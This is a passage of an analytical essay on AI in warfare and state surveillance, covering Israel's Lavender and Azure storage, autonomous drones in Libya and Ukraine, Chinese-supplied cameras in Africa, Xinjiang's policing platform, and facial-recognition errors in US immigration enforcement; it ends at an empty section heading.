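In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its products had helped to harm people in Gaza, though it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure in Europe. Microsoft investigated again, found evidence for parts of the report, and on 25 September disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry. In an interview that Pan-African News Wire (2025)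 republished, Abraham called this the first known case of a big technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military.

The effect was probably small. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the military, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Amazon and Google also share Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract that 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* values at $1.2 billion. Google has said that the contract is not for military work involving weapons or intelligence. As when Google left Maven, one company's refusal moved the work to another. Reporters had to uncover what the customer was doing, and the people whose calls were on the servers were not party to any of these contracts.

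### Is Palestine a laboratory?

Antony Loewenstein's book *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance tools on Palestinians and then exports them as proven. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, also describes companies rebranding tools from the occupation as public-safety products. Its director, Nadim Nashif, calls Palestinians "subjects in Israel's laboratory".

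This is a causal claim. It requires that a product's use on Palestinians came before its sale abroad and helped bring about that sale. Selling abroad what the army uses at home is not enough, since arms firms everywhere do that. The table applies this test to four cases.

| Product | Use on Palestinians | Foreign buyers | Does the order fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 900 drone (Elbit) | Gaza, from July 2014 | Chile and Colombia by 2012; Frontex, 2020 | Not for the first buyers |
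| Corsight face recognition | Gaza, from late 2023 | Essex Police, Britain, 2024 | Yes |
| Smart Shooter aiming systems | Trial at a Hebron checkpoint, 2022 | British Army, 2023 | Partly |
| The Gospel and Lavender | Gaza | None known | No sale |

Drones are the example campaigners cite most often. Global Voices' *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders* (2026) describes contracts worth €100 million that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, awarded in 2020 to Elbit and Israel Aerospace Industries for surveillance drones over the Mediterranean. The Israeli military has flown both companies' drones in Gaza. Their use there may have helped persuade Frontex, but Chile and Colombia had ordered Elbit's Hermes 900 before it flew in combat.

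Smart Shooter's remote-controlled turret comes closest to a trial on civilians. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted it over a Hebron checkpoint to fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and called the deployment a pilot. The turret's software helps an operator track a moving person. In 2023 the British Army spent £4.6 million on the company's rifle sights, which use similar tracking, but it wanted them for shooting down small drones, and a trial on pedestrians is weak evidence that they can do that. No public document shows that Essex Police chose Corsight because of Gaza either. Buyers' internal files could show whether use in Gaza or the West Bank influenced these purchases, but few are public.

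Israel's defence ministry reported a record $14.8 billion in arms exports for 2024. Missiles, rockets and air defence made up 48 percent, while intelligence, information and cyber systems made up 4 percent, or about $600 million. The ministry does not count AI separately, and some AI is built into the missiles and drones, so nobody can calculate AI's share from these figures. More than half of the exports went to Europe, where governments were rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

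Air defence is the largest category of exports. Germany, for example, agreed in 2023 to buy Arrow 3, an interceptor for long-range missiles, for about $3.5 billion. Air defence is also "battle-tested", but it does not fit the laboratory claim, because Israelis, not Palestinians, carried the risk of its early faults. If an interceptor fails, the missile lands on an Israeli town.

To build the language model, Unit 8200 drew on reservists who worked for Google, Meta and Microsoft, and some of the cameras that watch Palestinians come from the Chinese firm Hikvision. The army trained the model on millions of Palestinians' private conversations, in a dialect that companies could not learn from the internet. The speakers did not agree to this or gain from it. This is well documented, and it is a serious wrong even if nobody ever sells the result.

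### Would Israel have used these tools on any enemy?

*On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) defends Lavender as an inevitable part of the conflict. The army faced tens of thousands of fighters who lived among civilians, and Abraham's own sources agreed that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools. Israel was attacked from Gaza and did not choose it as a place to try out software. The army has since reportedly used Lavender in Lebanon too. All of this supports the view that the army used the tools where it was fighting.

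The looser limits on civilian deaths are also hard to explain by Palestinian weakness alone. Palestinians in Gaza had no vote in Israel and no effective court in 2014 or 2021 either, yet the army did not bomb junior militants at home in those wars. The shock of the October 2023 attack and the demands of Israeli leaders were new. Because of their weakness, the people being bombed could do nothing about the decision to loosen the limits.

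Lavender differs because it scores a whole population and so needs records on all of it. The Israeli army had these records long before the war because Israel had controlled Gaza's borders, its population registry and much of its telephone network for decades. Israel could not have scored every resident of a strong, distant enemy state this way.

The West Bank gives the clearest comparison, because Israel governs two populations there. Israeli settlers in Hebron live under Israeli civil law, while their Palestinian neighbours live under military law. Amnesty found that the settlers do not have to pass through the checkpoints with face scanners. The army's scanning thus divides people by legal status, as TWAIL's argument predicts, although the army could also be scanning only Palestinians because it regards only them as a threat.

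Israel has used a tool of this kind on its own citizens once. In March 2020 the government told the Shin Bet, the internal security service, to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19 through its secret database of phone locations. Within six weeks the Supreme Court ruled that this could not continue without a law from parliament. A year later the court restricted the tracking to people who refused to cooperate with contact tracers. Although the government had a strong public-health reason and errors led to quarantine rather than bombing, Israelis still got a court hearing, a law and limits on the tracking.

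## Autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine

An Israeli officer had to approve each strike on a man Lavender had marked, even if he spent only 20 seconds on it. Some drones remove that step because onboard software picks the target after launch. The first widely reported combat use of such a drone was in Libya in 2020, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the headlines suggested.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

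The UN-recognised government in Tripoli was then fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. Turkey armed the government, and the United Arab Emirates and Russia armed Haftar, despite a UN arms embargo. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the embargo for the Security Council, reported that drones "hunted down" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM that dives into its target and explodes. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

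The report establishes that Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, but not that one of these drones chose a target by itself or killed anyone. According to the crucial sentence, larger armed drones "or" autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, which leaves open which of them did. The same sentence describes the attacks as carried out "remotely", which suggests that a person was controlling the weapons. KPBS's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) explains that the Kargu-2 can fly with or without a pilot, and quotes the war-studies lecturer Jack McDonald's complaint that the panel did not make clear which mode the operators had used. STM said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

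Press reports put the attack in March 2020, but that is when the government's offensive began, and the panel's list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date for the Kargu-2. Ulrike Franke, a drone specialist, argued in Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* that only the label "lethal autonomous weapon" was new. She has a point, because the panel's list also includes the Israeli-made Harpy, a type of drone that has searched for radars and dived into them without a pilot since the 1990s.

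Libya's government had invited the Turks under a military agreement signed in November 2019, and Turkish weapons helped it win the west of the country. The people most at risk were Haftar's fighters, whom the government could lawfully attack. But when a drone has no data link, no operator can see that a soldier is trying to surrender.

### How software takes over from the pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio, so an enemy can cut the pilot off by transmitting noise on those frequencies. In Libya, Turkish jamming neutralised Haftar's drones. The signal also fades when the drone drops behind trees or buildings, which tends to happen in the last seconds before it hits.

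One way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that it trails, although the cable adds weight and limits the range. The other is to have software do the pilot's tasks.

| Type of control | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch | Effect of jamming the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Pilot | Pilot | The drone usually misses |
| Last-stretch guidance | Pilot | Software | Little, once the software has locked on |
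| Autonomous targeting | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | None |

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance over the last stretch of flight raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses nearly seven drones per hit without the guidance and between one and two with it. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes Ukrainian units flying drones with this guidance because they resist jamming. One model, the Bumblebee, came from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

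With last-stretch guidance, a person still chooses the target, although the pilot may be unable to call off the attack after losing the link. With autonomous targeting, the drone runs an image-recognition model, much like Maven's, on a small onboard computer. Analysts in Somalia could discard Maven's many false detections, but nobody can discard a false detection on a drone that has no link. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting the area, time and types of target, but an army can learn how often such a drone errs in a real city only by flying it there.

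### Ukraine's offer to foreign firms

The claim that untested weapons go to people who cannot refuse them is hardest to defend in the case of Ukraine. Ukraine is the weaker side in a war it did not choose, but it invites foreign companies to test their weapons there. In July 2025 Brave1, the government body that supports Ukrainian defence technology, launched the Test in Ukraine scheme. Companies ship their products and train Ukrainian users online, and Ukrainian forces then use the products at the front and send back reports. Brave1's top priorities are what the army needs most, including air defence, drones that intercept other drones, AI guidance and protection against glide bombs.

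Ukraine gets weapons and an early view of what foreign firms can make. The firms get results they can't get on a test range, and they can tell other buyers that their product has been used in war. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) calls the country a "live-fire lab" for officials, arms makers, programmers and investors.

The choice of Ukraine passes the *Belmont* commission's test, because a drone meant to withstand Russian jamming has to be tried against it somewhere. But Ukrainians get the faulty early versions. The American company Skydio sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, found that they coped badly with jamming, and designed an improved model, which American soldiers later received. Critics of AI testing describe the same order of exposure, but in Ukraine the first users had asked for the product and could complain about it.

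How far Ukrainians consented depends on which of them one asks about:

- **The government** agreed freely as far as the companies are concerned, since it can turn any of them away. Russia is the one that narrowed its choices. A dying patient who joins a drug trial is in a similar position. But the voters who elected that government did so in 2019, before the full-scale war, and martial law postponed the elections due in 2023 and 2024.
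- **Soldiers**, many of them conscripts, cannot refuse to serve, and a weapon that fails can get its operator killed. They do have some say over equipment, because Ukrainian units can order drones of their choice through Brave1's online market.
- **Civilians near the front** have no say about individual tests. Many of them presumably want anything that might stop Russian drones.
- **People in occupied areas** never had the chance to agree. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014.

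Crimea is the most awkward of these for Ukraine. Ukraine considers its residents citizens, but since the annexation they have not been able to vote in a Ukrainian election or petition a Ukrainian official. The army has an obvious military reason to fly there, as Crimea is full of Russian bases. There are no reports of deaths from the tests, but that is limited reassurance because the Russian authorities control what information leaves the peninsula. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* recounts that in September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had himself warned the UN that drones attacking people with "no human involved" were only a matter of time.

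Russian soldiers did not consent either. They are lawful targets, but Russia has drawn a disproportionate number of them from its prisons and from poor regions such as Tuva and Buryatia. Even in a war between two industrial states, the first people to face a new weapon may be those with little political influence.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city close to the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48 (Gizmodo, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). On 24 August the New York Times reported that no pilot had been guiding the drone.

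Its account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. According to Meduza, they found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain pictures it used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

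Radio silence alone would prove little, because a drone controlled through an optical fibre is silent too. The code is much better evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need to recognise anything. But all the experts and officials came from one side of the war, and the computers that the newspaper's reporters photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. The case that Russia is sending such drones to Zaporizhzhia is therefore stronger than the case that this particular drone was one of them.

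The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and left the software to select a target there, probably the propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and blew up nearby, before reaching the tanks. On the investigators' account, a person decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, and the software chose what to hit there and steered. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, but a hit on the tanks could have killed more people. As at Barisha and Minab, greater accuracy would not have made the attack harmless.

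This may not have been the first such attack. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, had already described another Russian drone that searched for its own targets and had attacked groups of people, including at markets. That entry is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of press coverage. Zaporizhzhia is the first case in which outsiders have described physical evidence in any detail.

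#### Was Zaporizhzhia a testing ground?

Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Russia has plenty of empty land for trials, and it would be unlikely to test an unreliable drone on a Russian petrol station. The war explains the location, since Russia fires nearly all its weapons at Ukraine and Zaporizhzhia is within easy reach. It does not explain why Russia aimed an experimental system at a civilian business, but Russia's record with ordinary drones is informative on that point.

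Russian pilots who could see their victims have killed far more civilians than autonomous drones are known to have killed. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, named short-range drones, whose operators see the target in real time, as the second driver of civilian casualties, according to UN Geneva. In Kherson alone, local officials counted at least 30 people killed and 483 injured by drones between May and mid-December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes on civilians near frontline amount to crimes against humanity* reports that a UN commission of inquiry reached that conclusion about such attacks. JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine* (2026) gives an estimate of 437 civilians killed in Ukraine in July 2026, of whom the three killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia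 were less than 1 percent.

Keeping a person at the controls therefore does not protect civilians if that person wants to kill them. Autonomy could still make things worse by letting an army launch more drones than it has pilots and by making it harder to establish who intended what.

Citizens of Russia, the stronger state, also face drones, though fewer. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports Russia's claim that attacks killed 250 civilians on its territory in the first half of 2026. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports at least 293 civilians killed in Ukraine in June alone.

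#### The response of the UN and the Red Cross

The day after the New York Times article, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated a call they first made in 2023 for binding rules on autonomous weapons. At the press briefing (UN Geneva, 2026), journalists asked about the three deaths, but neither organisation's representative would comment. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, but that things were moving that way.

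Gisel's statement is compatible with the Ukrainian account, because the drone was apparently searching for gas tanks, not people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects, and to limit the rest. A drone trained on propane tanks would escape the first ban, but one that flies into the wrong building might well fall under the second. Neither ban exists yet, because a treaty conference in November 2026 failed to agree on opening negotiations, which the ICRC (2026) said it regretted.

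On 7 September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by the reports and that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too (Global Issues, *AI*, 2026).

Victims' families in Ukraine have at least a possible route to compensation. In December 2025 more than 30 states signed a treaty to create a claims commission for the damage Russia has done there. Russia rejects it, and the signatories did not decide where the money would come from. No comparable body exists for people injured by drones in Africa.

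### Armed drones in African wars

The drones that have spread across Africa since 2020 are mainly remotely piloted, and there is no confirmed case of a drone choosing its own target there, in Libya or since. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, counted at least 943 civilians killed in some 50 drone strikes in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024, an average of about 19 per strike. The pace has since increased. Türk's office documented more than 1,000 civilians killed by drones in Sudan alone between January and May 2026, according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. In October, drones hit up to 15 of Sudan's power stations, some after flying as far as 1,500 kilometres (a UNICEF figure given in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*).

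Most of the drone suppliers are not Western. Ethiopia bombed Tigray, its rebel northern region, with drones from Turkey, China and Iran. Mali and Burkina Faso bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, a model Turkey had earlier used against Kurdish militants at home. In Sudan's civil war, the army flies Iranian and Turkish drones. Its opponent, the Rapid Support Forces, has used Chinese-made drones that UN experts and journalists have traced to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them.

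This counts against the prediction, drawn from TWAIL, that the risk would come mainly from the West. African governments bought most of these drones to use on their own territory, so the inequality that matters most is often between a government and the villages it bombs. Western companies are still involved indirectly. Nvidia does not sell its small computers in Russia, but Semafor reports that Russia can get them from resellers, and an armed group in the Sahel could do the same.

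Suing a supplier has not worked so far. In March 2025 Sudan took the United Arab Emirates to the International Court of Justice, accusing them of complicity in genocide by supporting the Rapid Support Forces. Two months later the Court removed the case from its list without examining the facts, because the Emirates had refused its jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention.

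## Surveillance in Xinjiang, Africa and immigration enforcement

Besides armed drones, many African governments have bought surveillance cameras, mainly from Chinese companies. Chinese police use such technology most heavily in Xinjiang, the western region where China tested its nuclear bombs. The Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples there are Chinese citizens, so here the gap in power is between a government and a minority it rules.

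### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang use a database system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The group had obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered its code, which dated from November 2017. Because the researchers had no password and never reached the platform's servers, they could see what the authorities wanted officials to collect and look for, but not how often the platform made errors.

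Officials visiting people's homes enter details as fine as the colour of a car or a person's height to the centimetre, and link them to a national identity number. The platform adds the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, along with records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It appears to cover everyone in Xinjiang, whatever their ethnicity or religion. Grounds for suspicion include:

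- using a phone registered to someone else
- using more electricity than "normal"
- leaving one's registered home area without police permission
- having any of 51 network tools on one's phone, including WhatsApp
- being related to someone who has a new phone number or links abroad

Officials also look out for people who donate to mosques, avoid using their front door or rarely talk to neighbours. The South China Morning Post reported that the platform alerts the authorities when someone fits any of 36 "person types".

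After an alert, an official investigates the person and may search their phone. The authorities can then put the person under house arrest or bar them from entering public places, leaving their home area or leaving China. They can also send the person to a "political education" camp without a trial or a lawyer. In 2019 Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and formally detained another 706. Together, these two groups were about two-thirds of the people flagged.

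China's government says it is fighting terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours on the lists had no clear connection with terrorism. Many of the rules are simple enough for a computer to apply without AI. Even if the platform measured a family's electricity use perfectly, it could still send police to their home.

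The evidence that Xinjiang was watched more heavily than the rest of China is stronger than the evidence that it was watched earlier, though the region is often called a laboratory for surveillance in the rest of the country. China's police began linking their databases nationally around 2000, and in 2003 they adopted a model of "intelligence-led policing" from Britain. The authorities stepped up surveillance in Tibetan areas after protests in 2008, and in Xinjiang after riots in Urumqi in 2009. They then took it further in Xinjiang than anywhere else, though the basic designs resemble those police were planning across the country.

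### Language models in Chinese policing

The 2017 app relied on officials to type in what they saw, whereas large language models can read reports, messages and transcripts directly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to trace how Chinese agencies are adopting these models. It found AI in use from policing to prisons, with iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, as a major supplier of systems built on language models. The government is also pressing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that police are exploring the Chinese model DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing.

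Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers would pay for better ones. According to Ryan and colleagues, the Chinese state is therefore funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages in text, audio and video. Some are already being tested. Israel's Unit 8200 also trained its own model on Palestinian conversations because the market had neglected the language of the people it wanted to monitor.

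Nobody has published error rates for these models. A mistranslated Uyghur message could plausibly lead to a detention, but no such case has been documented. Ryan and colleagues work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which receives money from Australia's defence department, and a human rights foundation paid for their study. Their account of what agencies are buying comes from Chinese procurement documents and is probably sound, but those documents are weaker evidence of how the police use the software.

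In May 2026 the campaign group Human Rights in China described private Chinese companies developing products that build detailed profiles of individuals and try to predict their behaviour (HRIC, 2026). It expected the use of these products to spread beyond China.

### Zimbabwe and the African faces

In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to set up facial recognition across Zimbabwe, and in return Zimbabwe was to send it photographs of its citizens. CloudWalk had trained its software mostly on Asian faces and wanted African ones so it could sell a better product elsewhere. Writers on digital colonialism often cite the deal. If it went ahead as planned, it would be one of the clearest cases of a company using people in a poor country to improve its AI.

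It is unclear whether Zimbabwe ever sent the photographs. The evidence conflicts:

- Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported in May 2018 that CloudWalk was still waiting for the database and was training its software on data it had collected itself.
- The Zimbabwe Independent later published research reporting that the deal stalled when the government learned that the data would go to China to perfect the company's product, and asked for a discount.
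- The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* gives a similar account, in which the government demanded better terms and another Chinese company, Hikvision, then made an offer.
- Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) describes CloudWalk as already harvesting the data of millions of registered voters.
- Travers (2024), in *Algorithmic Coloniality*, considers the transfer confirmed, on the basis of press reports, a deleted Chinese newspaper article and interviews.

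The accounts of a stalled deal are more specific than those of a completed transfer. The deleted article came from the same 2018 coverage in which CloudWalk was still waiting for its data. No one has produced a document showing a transfer. The safest conclusion is that Zimbabwe's government agreed to trade its citizens' facial data and may never have handed it over.

The reported dispute over price also suggests that this was not simply a case of a powerful company exploiting a weak state. A CloudWalk director said the Zimbabweans had come to China seeking a broad package of infrastructure and technology. Their government recognised that the data was valuable and bargained over it. But the data it was selling belonged to people who had no part in the negotiation and, by Travers's account, no independent body to complain to about the cameras.

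Privacy International, a British campaign group, relayed reports that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had received $20 million by March 2020 to start a camera network in Zimbabwe, as part of a five-year project worth $100 million. The government had also given Huawei an income tax exemption backdated to 2009. According to *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*, a report from the Zimbabwean news site CITE, the authorities are now installing cameras with facial recognition in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls, and say the cameras will improve road safety and identify traffic offenders.

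There is little sign that the cameras have helped fight crime. Travers cites a review of court records from 2020 that found no public conviction based on them. The government had put them in city centres where crime was no higher than elsewhere, and most of Travers's ten informants, all Zimbabwean professionals, thought they were meant to watch the opposition. Their fear is reasonable, but direct evidence for it is limited. In 2020 three opposition activists said state agents had abducted and tortured them, and the government used location data to dispute their account. Travers thinks it very likely that the authorities had used the camera network to target them. A minister said the data came from their phones and their car's movements, which can be collected without facial recognition.

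### Kenya, Uganda and what the cameras achieved

Kenya has a longer record to examine. After a series of terrorist attacks, including the 2013 assault on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, the government commissioned a police camera and communications system for Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, built it with Huawei equipment for about 15 billion shillings, then roughly $170 million. At a Huawei event that Gibson reported on, a Safaricom manager said the attacks had damaged tourism, with foreign visitor numbers down 11.1 percent in 2014.

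Huawei claimed that crime in the areas with its system fell by 46 percent in 2015. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared this with police figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed. Coda Story found that Huawei had since removed the claim from its website.

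The police figures show that Huawei's number was unreliable, but they do not prove that the system failed, because better communications can also lead the police to record more crimes. *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Kenya's interior minister announced cameras for Nairobi and five other towns. One of his reasons was rising petty crime in central Nairobi, which the police had been watching on camera for more than a decade.

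Uganda's police bought a Huawei CCTV system for $126 million in 2019, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019), and said it would cut violent crime. After deadly protests in November 2020, they confirmed using the cameras to find some of the 836 people they had arrested. 256 Business News' *Expanded policing and surveillance drive 10pc drop in crime* reports police figures showing that recorded cases in greater Kampala fell from about 218,000 in 2024 to 195,764 in 2025. The police credit both technology and a new network of local police posts, which by then covered 56 percent of the country. Without a comparison between areas with and without cameras, it isn't possible to say how much of the fall was due to either.

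The widest study so far, published by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain in March 2026, covers 11 African countries. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* summarises the study's main finding, that there was "no compelling evidence" of less crime or terrorism overall. Almost none of the countries had a law specifically on cameras in public places, facial recognition or AI. Together they had spent at least $2 billion. The full total is unknown because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and incomplete ones for the other nine, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026).

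Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American AI policy overlooks this kind of harm because it regulates AI by how much computing power a model needs. They have a point, since face-matching software needs far less than a leading chatbot and would fall below any such limit. But their description of the tools as arriving "under the guise of technological partnership" understates how much governments wanted them.

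CSIS counted 73 Huawei "safe city" agreements in 52 countries up to 2019. Income predicted whether a country had signed one about as well as political freedom did, which suggests that price mattered as well as a wish for control. Huawei also sold such systems to Western cities. In Africa, the buyers were governments that already had power over the people the cameras would watch, so the sales don't fit the idea that suppliers pick a weak country to try out an unfinished product. The suppliers were mostly Chinese, whereas the TWAIL account would lead us to expect mostly Western ones.

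### False matches and missed matches

CloudWalk wanted African faces because facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A **false match** occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a **false non-match** when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

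A false match can lead an immigration officer to mistake someone for a stranger with a deportation order, while a refugee can fail to prove who they are because of a false non-match and go without food or shelter.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has tested hundreds of these algorithms. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on picture quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, will cause more of them. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because people of the same sex, age and origin resemble one another more than randomly chosen strangers do, and because software trained on few examples of a group is worse at telling its members apart.

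In 2019 NIST found that false match rates in face recognition often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters a great deal and that CloudWalk's interest in Zimbabwe made technical sense.

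These differences matter most when the police search a large database. A rough estimate for someone who is not in it is:

expected false matches = images in the database × false match rate

The table applies the formula to a database of one million images and to one of 1.2 billion, about the size of the collection available to American immigration agents.

| False match rate | 1 million images | 1.2 billion images |
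|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 120 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 12,000 |

In the smaller database, a person from a group with the lowest false match rate has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false match. If their group's rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 63 percent. In the larger database, the threshold would have to allow only one false match in 12 billion comparisons to bring the chance back to 10 percent.

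The formula oversimplifies the problem, because a large database often holds several pictures of each person and, as NIST notes, some search algorithms do not make a separate comparison with every image. But NIST also warns that the differences grow when both the database and the people searched include many members of an affected group, which describes an immigration database well.

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest test of database searches. A strong overall ranking does not guarantee equal treatment, because an algorithm with a low average error rate can still have a high rate for one group. NIST publishes false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth, so a government can check for such differences before buying an algorithm.

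Not every police force uses a leading algorithm. In December 2025 Britain's government published tests of the software its police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. Britain's Black and Asian citizens can vote and sue, but the police had been using the software on them for years before the government published these results.

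### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Since May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints in the street, and the app searches government records for a match. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that agents had used it on suspected undocumented immigrants and on American protesters. According to an internal government document cited by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), people cannot opt out and the government keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens.

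In the same year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE also hired Palantir for $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, planned to buy an iris-scanning app, and contracted with Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of pictures copied from the internet. ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), released a version of the face-scanning app for local police that year. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants, reports that this version tells officers only whether to release the person or contact ICE. It is no longer in Google's app store, and it's unclear whether any police force used it.

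#### Documented errors

In October 2025, ICE officers in Oregon scanned the face of a woman they had detained. According to the AI Incident Database, their facial recognition app gave two different names for her in separate scans, both wrong. The officers could at least see from the conflicting names that something was wrong, whereas a single wrong name would have looked like a correct match.

An officer who trusts that answer may ignore better evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told his staff it treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. That would make automation bias official policy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, has not published its rules for the app. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under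 Law, a civil rights group, is seeking government records on it through a freedom-of-information case.

Nobody outside the government knows how often Mobile Fortify is wrong. Only one error has been confirmed, which may mean that errors are rare, or that people who are deported quickly have no chance to report them. Ordinary policing offers a partial comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. Police held one of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not. Another, Robert Williams, sued Detroit, which in 2024 paid him $300,000 and agreed to restrict how its police use the technology. People facing deportation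 have no right to a lawyer at public expense, which makes a similar lawsuit much harder for them.

#### Citizens and non-citizens

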